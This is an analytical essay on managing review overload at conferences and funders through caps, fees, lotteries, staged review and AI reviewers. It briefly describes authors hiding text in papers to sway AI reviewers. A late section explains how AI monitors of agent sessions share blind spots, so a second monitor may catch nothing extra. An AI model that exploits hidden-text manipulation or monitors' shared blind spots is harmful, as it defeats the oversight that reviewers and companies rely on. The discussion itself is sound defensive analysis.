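An office that collects incident reports can hardly ask for fewer of them, but a conference or funder has some control over what it receives. It can limit how much each person submits, charge a fee, choose by lottery, or judge most submissions by a quick comparison. The value of each measure depends on how much reviewing it saves, whether better work gets through, and whom it keeps out.

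### Limits on each author

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, and at most one of those may have no author qualified to review. To qualify, an author needs an accepted paper at one of 25 listed conferences and journals. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

ICLR's organisers report in a post explaining the limits that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the programme committee. They desk-rejected a quarter of those papers and accepted the ones that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. If they desk-rejected few other papers, about one in 12 accepted papers had no author on the committee.

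Reviewers at ICLR don't see authors' names, so prejudice probably doesn't explain newcomers' lower acceptance rate. The one-paper limit therefore applies to a group whose papers are weaker on average, although the organisers say many were excellent.

The limit could not have removed many papers in 2026. About 40% of the group's papers had authors who submitted more than one such paper. Blocking all of those would have cut submissions by 8%, and the limit would have cut fewer because it lets each author keep one. The 20-paper limit affects even fewer people. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted.

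Even with its limits, ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, according to STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. It might have received even more without them. STOC also has a limit, of five papers per author. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25 and has the same one-paper rule as ICLR. The journal TMLR has introduced yearly quotas.

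ICLR's organisers admit that their limits will hurt some good researchers, such as established scientists who have published in other fields and junior ones with several strong papers to resubmit after poor reviews. They also acknowledge that qualified reviewers now have an incentive to be listed as authors on papers they didn't work on. A newcomer who knows a reviewer willing to do this can get round the rule, so it most disadvantages people without contacts. The organisers still believe that leaving the system unchanged would have burdened far more authors.

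The rules also demand too little reviewing from productive groups. If a paper has any qualified authors, at least one of them must review three or more papers, and anyone who is an author on three or more papers must review at least six. ICLR's papers received about four reviews each in 2026. A senior researcher who is the only qualified author on 20 papers could therefore satisfy the rules by writing six reviews, while those 20 papers would receive about 80.

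Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the one-paper limit and two stricter rules of their own. The simulated authors go through three yearly rounds of reviews as noisy as those at NeurIPS. In the table, the newest authors are those who arrived in the latest round, about 29% of the total.

| Rule | Reviewing hours saved | Best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|
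| No limit | None | 91% | None blocked |
| ICLR's one-paper limit | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Each lead author submits only their best two | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The simulation probably makes the rules based on past acceptance look worse than they are. Its newcomers are as able as anyone else, and its authors with an accepted paper are only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest, so the rules block papers about as good as those they let in. Acceptance rates at ICLR suggest a bigger difference in quality.

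The two-paper rule saves the most time because it makes authors screen their own work. It also excludes some excellent papers, since about 6% of the best 3% of papers are their author's third or later submission. Its benefit depends on the assumption that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer would.

Limits on grant applications have had similar results. NIH (2025) found that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round. From September 2025, it accepted only six a year from each principal investigator, a limit it expected to affect relatively few people. The limit also covers the 2027 funding rounds, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The limit protects panels from a few extreme cases, but cutting one investigator's applications from 40 to six reduces a round of 35,000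 by only about 0.1%.

Applications have continued to rise despite the limit. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, before small-business applications had arrived, compared with the previous record of 33,640 in May 2026. To cope, most panels discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half. NIH adopted this practice after a gap in government funding in 2025 forced it to miss many review meetings.

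In a round of 35,000 applications, that saves roughly 5,000 to 7,000 discussions, far more work than the limit on investigators is likely to save. Three reviewers still write a critique of every application, so it doesn't save reading. NIH can still fund applications in the middle third without discussing them.

### Fees and deadlines

Raising the cost of submitting discourages people who expect to fail. In Bergstrom and Gross's example of an elite journal, doubling the cost could lower the share of authors who submit from about 74% to 55%. The journal would have a quarter less reviewing to do, and the authors who stopped submitting would be those with the lowest chances of acceptance.

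That calculation assumes the cost matters equally to everyone. A $200 fee matters little to a company laboratory but a great deal to a student, so it would also favor authors with more money. Charging only for an author's second and later papers would spare most newcomers. Tang and colleagues note that some computer science conferences now charge fees, but give no figures on whether the fees have improved submissions.

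Fees have an advantage over long application forms. A form that takes an extra 20 hours uses up the applicant's time and gives reviewers more to read, while a fee can pay for reviewing. But even at $50 an hour, six hours of reviewing would require a fee of $300 per paper.

Deadlines can make people apply before they are ready, because the next chance may be a year away. Starting in 2015, the US National Science Foundation let researchers apply to some of its earth-science programmes at any time, and applications roughly halved. This saves reviewers a lot of work without barring anyone from applying. But the drop doesn't show that the missing proposals were weak, and some researchers may have just put off applying.

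Tang and colleagues mention that some philosophy journals accept papers only during certain parts of the year, which gives referees time to catch up. But if authors hold their papers until the journal reopens, the same work arrives all at once.

The ideal submission requirement would be easy for people who understand their own work and hard for those who don't. TMLR reports that when one of its editors invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for desk rejection, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. STOC now requires a video with each submission for a similar reason. It also publishes all submissions under their authors' names, so that people send only work they will stand behind.

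Ten papers that an editor already planned to reject can't show how often such a test would exclude good work. It could disadvantage authors who are shy or speak little English, and someone would also have to watch the videos.

### Lotteries

Funders such as the British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation draw lots between proposals that reviewers consider about equally good. If reviewers can hardly tell those proposals apart, the lottery lowers the quality of what gets funded only slightly. Suppose a funder can support 100 of 1,000 proposals, and the average scores from two sets of its reviewers would correlate at 0.55, as at NeurIPS in 2014. Each set's scores would then have a correlation of √0.55, or 0.74, with the quality that reviewers agree on.

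The 100 highest-scoring proposals score an average of 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so their average quality is 0.74 × 1.755, or about 1.30. If the funder instead supports the top 50 and draws the other 50 at random from the next 100, the winners' average quality is about 1.25, only about 4% lower.

A lottery among borderline proposals gives each the same chance, so a famous name no longer helps there. It doesn't help unusual proposals that reviewers scored too low to enter. It also saves little work, because reviewers still have to score every proposal first and skip only the argument over which borderline ones to choose. It might even attract more applications, as noisier reviewing does in Adda and Ottaviani's model.

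A lottery before review saves much more time. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology, introduced one in October 2026. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) says that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Most authors who did no reviewing had submitted only one paper, so a limit of one paper each, like ICLR's, would not have reduced the load much.

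Under the new policy, each submission must either name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for any leftover reviewing capacity. One person can support at most two submissions, which could mean doing ten reviews. The policy openly makes capacity the bar for unsupported papers, because their chance of a review depends on how much spare reviewing time the people named on other papers provide.

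Suppose that 62% of 17,000 submissions have support, each supported submission brings four reviews, and every paper needs three. The spare reviews would cover about 3,500 of the 6,460 unsupported papers, or 54%. If each supported submission brought only three and a half reviews, the spare reviews would cover 27% of the unsupported papers.

The draw ignores quality, so an excellent unsupported paper has the same chance as a fabricated one. It mainly excludes newcomers without contacts. An outsider can nominate a qualified non-author, but that person must vouch for the paper as well as do the reviewing. ACL Rolling Review also plans to match newcomers with mentors and has broadened the ways to qualify. No results are available yet.

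### A lottery that authors choose to enter

Tang and colleagues analyse a voluntary lottery before review. Researchers can accept, say, a 10% risk that the journal will reject their paper unread. Reviewers then have fewer papers to read and judge them more accurately. In the model, researchers with weak papers lose little by entering and do enter if they care enough about the quality of what their field publishes, while those with strong papers stay out.

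Whether this improves selection depends on how fast review noise grows with load. If a share *w* of papers reaches the reviewers, the noise in the model becomes

new noise = old noise × *w*ᵍ,

where *g* measures how sensitive noise is to load. With *g* at 0.06, the researchers' estimate from ICLR, removing 10% of papers reduces noise by only 0.6%. With *g* at 8, the value they use in most of their simulations, it reduces noise by 57%.

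They also calculated how large *g* must be for the lottery to help if every author enters. At the noise level they estimated for ICLR, *g* must be about 1 for a venue that accepts 10% of papers and more than 20 for one that accepts 20% or more. On those figures, the lottery would do more harm than good.

But that noise level is probably far too low. It implies that the scores of two independent committees would correlate at about 0.95, while the correlation at NeurIPS was 0.55. To match NeurIPS, the model would need a noise level of roughly 0.23 instead of 0.065. Tang and colleagues report results for levels of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.2, a venue that accepts 10% of papers would benefit if *g* were above 0.20, which means that noise must rise by at least about 15% when load doubles. At 0.3, *g* would only have to be above 0.12, a rise of about 9%. A venue that accepts 32% would need a rise of about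 40%, even at the higher noise level.

At ICLR the estimated rise was only about 4%. The lottery might therefore help a funder that supports one proposal in ten, but only if heavier loads affect its reviewers somewhat more than the ICLR estimate. It looks unpromising for a large conference that accepts a quarter or more of its submissions.

Even in the simulations with *g* at 8, voluntary entry works better in small communities, because one author's choice matters less in a large one. The gain in quality roughly halves between 100 and 500 authors. If half the authors care only about their own publications, the others preserve 88% of the gain. If the journal can set the risk of rejection itself, it does best by raising it to about 45% and putting almost no effort into reviewing. Authors who know that a paper is weak can also help more simply by not submitting it.

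### Quick comparisons before full reviews

Arbuzov and colleagues propose to save time by giving full reviews only to papers that do well in a quick comparison. For every 1,000 submissions, the process would work as follows:

1. An automated check turns back 200 papers for poor writing or basic errors.
2. Each submission provides one author as a reader. Readers sort short summaries in sets of ten, from best to worst, and twenty people sort each paper. This takes 1,600 hours.
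3. The 300 papers with the best rankings each get three full reviews, which takes 1,800 hours.
4. The conference combines the rankings with the reviews and accepts 245 papers.

The total is 3.4 hours per submission, compared with 6 when every paper gets three full reviews. Adding the half hour that authors would spend correcting their AI-written summary would bring it to 3.9.

Nobody has measured how accurately people judge papers in such comparisons. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that placing a summary within a set of ten is as accurate as one full review, then test what happens if it isn't.

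| | Papers between the top 3% and top 10% that get in | Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again |
|---|---|---|
| Three full reviews for every paper | 74% | 51% |
| Staged review, as assumed | 95.5% | 73% |
| Comparisons twice as noisy | 90.5% | 65% |
| Comparisons three times as noisy | 85.8% | 60% |
| Readers of the same paper share part of their error | 81.5% | 57% |

The staged process does well because it averages many opinions. In the model, the noise in one judgement has a variance 2.45 times that of the papers' quality. The average of *n* independent judgements therefore correlates with quality at

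1 / √(1 + 2.45/*n*).

The figure is 0.74 for three full reviews and 0.94 for twenty comparisons, though sorting into sets loses a little of this information. Getting the same improvement from full reviews alone would take about fifteen reviews, or 30 hours, per paper.

Averaging works only if readers make different mistakes. If a summary leaves out the part of a proof that makes a paper important, all twenty readers will underrate it. Suppose half of the noise comes from the summary and is therefore the same for every reader. The average of twenty comparisons would then correlate with quality at 1/√(1 + 1.225 + 1.225/20), or 0.66, which is worse than three independent full reviews. The later reviews could still remove papers with misleadingly good summaries, but good papers that had already been screened out would never reach them. This is the main risk for new theory and other work that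 is hard to explain briefly.

Staged review would be most useful to selective organisations. When the simulated conference accepts 10% of papers instead of 25%, the share of deserving papers that get in falls from 63% to 51% if every paper gets three full reviews, but only from 81% to 75% under staged review. A shorter version of the process takes 2 hours per submission. It is as accurate as the present system only if the assumption about the comparisons is correct, and it does worse if readers are twice as noisy as assumed.

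The process excludes no one in advance, but 70% of authors would get no written review. They would receive an automated report and, if their paper reached the comparisons, its average rank in them. A new researcher might miss the written comments more than an established one would.

### Applicants who rank one another

The ALMA observatory in Chile already uses ranking in sets of ten on a large scale. It receives requests for more than seven times the observing time it has. Until 2019, panel members each read about 100 proposals and met to discuss the better ones. Since 2021, nearly every team that applies has had to name a member to rank ten proposals alone. If that person doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal.

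Distributed peer review spreads the work without reducing it. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports 10,702 reviews by 158 people in 2019 and 15,931 by 1,106 people in 2025, although there were fewer proposals in 2025. The average per person fell from 68 reviews to 14, and the panels no longer had to travel to meetings.

The results look much like those of the panels before discussion. The same regions did well under both systems, though East Asian applicants did moderately better after the change. The top proposals covered as wide a range of topics as before. Reviewers disagreed greatly, and 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank. Reviewers later rated a sample of one another's comments, judging 54% high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality.

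ALMA also provides unusual evidence about load, because the number of proposals per reviewer fell sharply. Before discussion, two panel members ranked a pair of proposals in the same order 56% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Applicants acting as reviewers had far fewer proposals to read but agreed no more often. If heavy loads made reviewers much less consistent, the applicants would probably have agreed more often than the panel members.

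Other changes may have hidden an effect on how much reviewers agreed. Panels consisted mostly of senior researchers, whereas a team can nominate a student as its reviewer, though agreement hardly varied with career stage. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names from reviewers at the same time, which may have removed a shared bias that had made them agree.

Panels agreed more after discussion, on 63% to 71% of pairs. Discussion may correct mistakes, or it may only lead people to persuade one another. ALMA partly makes up for the lack of discussion by now giving each proposal ten reviews instead of about six.

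The same data allow a rough check on staged review. If opinions are normally distributed, reviewers who order about 56.5% of pairs the same way have opinions that correlate at about 0.2. Arbuzov and colleagues' assumption implies a correlation of 0.29. ALMA's rankings would therefore be about 1.6 times as noisy as the paper assumes, which is within the range where its process still beats three full reviews. But ALMA's reviewers read whole proposals, and reading summaries might lead to more mistakes, especially shared ones.

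Applicants who judge their rivals may be tempted to rank them too low. The UK's *distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, for researchers seeking time on the publicly funded computers of the AI Research Resource, warns that anyone who consistently gives poor or unsubstantiated scores will have their own application rejected.

At ALMA, applicants have little temptation to mark rivals down because the ten proposals each of them reviews are a tiny part of the competition. In an AI safety call with 40 applicants, ten proposals would be a quarter of the competition, and many of the people who understand a proposal would be its author's collaborators or direct competitors. A funder could divide applicants into two groups with separate budgets and have each group rank the other's proposals. Nobody could then gain by marking down the proposals they ranked, but if one group happened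 to have more good proposals, some of them would go unfunded while weaker ones in the other group were funded.

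## Can AI reviewers remove the limit?

Caps, lotteries and ranking by applicants ration people's reading time or share it out differently. An AI model can read every submission, often for less than a dollar each. Whether this ends the shortage depends on the job people give the model.

A model can help a person write a review, which raises capacity only if the person spends less time on each case. It can also sort cases so people read the ones that seem to need attention. Better sorting lets the same reviewers find more of the good cases, but the cutoff still depends on how many cases arrive, and people see only what the model passes on. If the model decides alone, the number of decisions no longer depends on human hours, but its mistakes go uncorrected unless someone looks for them.

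### Helping a human reviewer

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 for automatic feedback. An AI system, built on a model now long out of date, read each chosen review alongside the paper and privately sent the reviewer suggestions, such as making a vague criticism specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version had been revised preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases, though the sample included only reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions. In the feedback group, 32.3% of papers were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

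The trial is good evidence that AI feedback can make reviews clearer. The feedback did not save reviewers time, since they had another message to read and often a review to rewrite.

AAAI, another large AI conference, added a complete AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labeled as AI-generated, gave no score and replaced no human reviewer. AAAI still needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before.

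In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. People rated the AI reviews worse than human ones for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful advice. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgement of novelty and importance, and some people said the long reviews gave them extra work.

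Every paper got an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show whether decisions improved. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 flaws planted in published papers. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the flaws in how a paper presented its significance. AI models planted these flaws and judged whether the reviews had found them, so the test could overlook faults that models in general tend to miss.

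Some reviewers use AI without being asked to by the organisers. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. They matched papers that had exactly one such review with similar papers that had none but the same other scores. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and among borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, so those who did may simply have been more generous or more rushed than the rest.

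NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that avoids this problem. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work alone, to use an AI model freely, or to use one with more guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which ones were written with AI. This should show whether AI improves reviews, but the organisers would also have to compare the hours each review took to learn whether AI raises capacity.

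### Sorting cases for people to read

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain uses AI to find biomedical proposals with little chance of success. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot, in which a person checks the suggested rejections. In 2025 the software flagged 122 of 714 applications, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Even if the checks took no time and confirmed every rejection, prescreening would save only 17% of the full reviews.

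MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects, gives its software more authority, letting it pass some applications, fail others and send the rest to staff. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved the screening time for more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Screening them all by hand would have taken about 190 hours, or under four minutes each, so the tool replaced a quick look rather than a careful review.

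*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on research grants, in which six models scored 2,267 applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. The best model's ranking, averaged over ten differently worded prompts, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Human reviewers also agreed little with each other. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer.

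If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.242, each reviewer's scores correlate at √0.242, or about 0.49, with their shared judgement of quality. The model's scores correlate at 0.186 with a single reviewer's, and dividing that by 0.49 gives a rough estimate of 0.38 for the model's correlation with the shared judgement. By this estimate, the model was somewhat worse than one human reviewer.

The next table applies this to the earlier funder, which has time for 125 full reviews. It shows what share of the best tenth of proposals would get one.

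| How the funder chooses | 1,000 proposals | 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13% | 6% |
| By the UKRI study's best model (correlation 0.38) | 30% | 18% |
| By the signal in the earlier example (0.5) | 38% | 23% |
| By a much better model (0.8) | 64% | 41% |

Thelwall and colleagues had to use models small enough to run on a secure computer, and could give them only two sections of each application. Stronger models given the whole application would probably do better. But if submissions doubled, even with a model that had a correlation of 0.8, the funder would fully review only 41% of the best proposals, compared with the original 38%.

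AI may well cause such an increase, because it also helps applicants write. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. The figures do not show how much of the rise is due to AI.

Comparing proposals with each other may work better than scoring them one at a time. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that compared more than 70 proposals in over a thousand pairings. The process took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual first round. On more than 200 past applications, the AI ranking was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the projects that eventually won funding. This test can't reveal good proposals that both the model and the reviewers missed, because it treats every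 unfunded proposal as correctly rejected. Stanford Impact Labs still has people review every proposal.

### Letting the model decide

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a language model classify reports from the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk, without a person reviewing each one. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models' answers with the classifications two experts agreed on for ten incidents. The experts first classified the incidents separately, then settled their differences.

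The experts often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This comparison favours the models a little, because a joint verdict is less noisy than one person's opinion.

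Half of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the eight, study the mistakes and propose clearer instructions. With these instructions, it matched the experts' level of agreement on every classification. But the researchers wrote and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. They plan a larger study that will set some incidents aside for testing.

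Classifying incidents is a sensible use for a model. A wrong label distorts a statistic but leaves the report in the database, and staff can reclassify everything when a better model is available. If a model instead decided which reports to discard, its mistakes would be much harder to find.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might rely on a model alone in exceptional cases, such as emergency funding or grants too small to justify an expert's time. They also suggest using one in place of a lottery. Given two proposals, their best model would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A lottery has the advantage that applicants can't improve their odds by learning what kind of proposal it favors.

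### What do AI reviewers favour?

A model trained to predict past decisions tends to favour projects that resemble past winners. La Caixa's software was trained on successful applications, so it may underrate good work unlike anything the foundation has funded. A person who checks the rejections can correct this, but only if they don't defer to the model.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested whether people defer in this way. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 projects alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written explanation. The explanations may have led people to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential. This is worrying because an explanation is supposed to help people notice when the model is wrong. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports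 that reviewers considered at least one of the AI's stated reasons incorrect in 53% of the cases that both they and the tool had failed. A model can therefore reach the same verdict as a person for reasons the person would reject.

Applicants' use of AI may make unusual ideas rarer before review begins. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that US grant proposals with more AI involvement were less distinctive. The researchers examined 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). They did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so people with conventional ideas may have been more likely to use it.

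AI reviewers might also favour text that AI helped to write. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three AI conferences, and at first found what appeared to be a systematic effect. The same pattern could appear without favouritism if AI-assisted reviews are generous to weak papers in general and weak papers are more often AI-assisted.

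There is less direct evidence on whether AI reviewers favor polish and length. Models that score answers during training can learn people's preference for long, confident ones, and a model that reviews proposals could plausibly have the same bias. An AI reviewer that finds errors well but judges importance poorly would also tend to score a tidy, minor project above a rough, important one. A funder could test this by checking whether scores change across versions of a proposal that differ only in length and style.

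Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers with hidden text in their papers. ICLR treats this as collusion or attempted collusion, and also holds the reviewer responsible if the hidden text leads to a favourable AI-written review. ICML can reject every paper by any author involved in manipulation, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues' *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. ICML lets reviewers use AI within limits if the paper's authors consent, while NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with AI models it has not approved.

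Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without breaking any rule. Jessica Hullman argues in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that authors can game any automated signal that directs attention, and that such signals will also shape later research. If a model rewards papers for passing certain statistical checks, authors will work on passing them and may neglect theory or exploratory work. Hullman considers checks for basic violations, such as invented references, less controversial than automated judgements of scientific quality. ICLR keeps a person involved even in the simpler task. For its 2026 conference, it used software to find papers and reviews that AI might have written, but said it would act against a paper only if a chair found concrete evidence of a problem.

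### The same mistake many times

Suppose 100 good but unusual proposals each go to three human reviewers, who decide by majority. Each reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of such proposals, and their mistakes are independent. The majority then rejects 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22% of them. If the 22 rejected applicants try another funder with different reviewers, about 22% of them, or five, are rejected again.

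Now suppose both funders use the same AI model, which wrongly rejects only 20 of the 100 proposals. It does slightly better than the people at first, but it rejects the same 20 every time.

| Who decides | Still rejected after one try | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent people, by majority | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| The same model each time | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A different model each time, with half of its mistakes common to all models | 20 | 11 | 10 |

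Human reviewers are less independent than this, since many share a bias against novelty. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. Using models from two different companies lowered the agreement by only about two percentage points.

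Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but it shows that a second model seldom gives a rejected applicant a new chance.

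These models are now old, but newer ones have the same tendency. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions tended to err on the same cases when grading work against a scoring guide. They still did when the researchers switched to each company's more capable version. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders whose marks served as the standard.

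### AI that checks AI

The case for AI reviewers is strongest when the alternative is a four-minute glance or no reader at all. People cannot read millions of agent sessions, and overloaded officials may never open a public incident report. A model can read them all, with the same attention from first to last. It can also find technical errors that experts miss but can often confirm quickly once they are pointed out. When a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed flaw could do far more harm, it makes sense to run the model on everything.

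People can't confirm a judgement of importance so easily. It may take years to learn whether a new theory of AI systems' goals is useful, and researchers may still disagree then. In the meantime, funders can only compare a model's judgement with that of human reviewers, who often disagree with each other. In such a test, a model would look inaccurate whether it was better or worse than the reviewers at recognising important work.

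When AI models check other AI models, shared mistakes become a safety problem. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others' answers. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. They also gave too little credit to more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they got the question wrong themselves.

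Suppose two AI monitors each miss 20% of an agent's bad sessions, and an alert from either one reaches a person. Together they miss only 4% of bad sessions if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same sessions, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. A company can measure the overlap by running both monitors on sessions it already knows are bad and counting those that both miss.

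Kim and colleagues' results come mostly from exam-style questions, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring. A model may easily recognise another model's misbehaviour even if both would give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question. But the results undermine the assumption that a monitor from a different company provides an independent check.

### Full reviews of rejected cases

If a model rejects cases that nobody reads, its users can't learn how many good ones they lose. They can estimate this by giving full reviews to a random sample of the rejected cases:

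1. Draw the sample from everything the model rejected, including the cases it ranked last.
2. Mix these cases with ones the model passed, and don't tell reviewers which are which.
3. Review them all to the usual standard and count how many of the model's rejections the reviewers would approve.
4. Multiply that share by the total number the model rejected.

Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals, and its model rejects 875 of them. If the funder gives full reviews to 20 of those and approves one, the best estimate is that 5% of the rejected proposals, or about 44, deserved to pass. But with so few reviews, the true number could plausibly be from 1 to about 220. If the funder does this for five rounds and approves 5 of the 100 proposals it reviews, the plausible range narrows to between 14 and 99 per round. Several small funders that use similar models could combine their samples to narrow the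 range sooner.

The 20 reviews use a sixth of this funder's capacity for a round. The funder can learn more from them by sampling some groups more heavily, such as proposals just below the cutoff or on unfamiliar subjects, then weighting the results to correct for this. An approved proposal counts as ten if it had a one-in-ten chance of selection, and as fifty if it had a one-in-fifty chance. Every rejected proposal must have some chance of selection, or the funder will learn nothing about the kind it leaves out.

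Reviewers' random errors make the result harder to interpret. If reviewers approve 5% of weak proposals by chance, they will approve about 5% of the sample even when the model has made no mistakes. A second, independent panel could review the approved proposals again, though it might have the same biases as the first. Better still, the funder could support some of these projects and compare their results with those of projects the model passed.

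MIT Solve has done a small version of this check. Staff examined 80 of its tool's pass-or-fail decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the other cases, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed. It had failed two that people passed, but on a second look, reviewers decided that the tool had been right about one and that the other would not have reached the semi-final. This is encouraging, but MIT Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 decisions were rejections. If half were, one mistake in 40 would be consistent with a true error rate among rejections as high as 13%.

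Before a funder lets a model reject proposals, it can measure how many good ones would be lost, without any extra reviews. Stafford (2026) describes a "shadow experiment", led by UKRI, in which staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, but every proposal still goes through the normal process. The organisers can then count how many of the proposals expected to fail were liked by reviewers. A funder could test a model in the same way. UKRI also plans to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. Both methods treat the reviewers' decisions as correct, and a test on old applications can't show how people will write once they know a model will read their proposals first. A funder that adopts the model would therefore still need to review a random sample of its rejections in every round.
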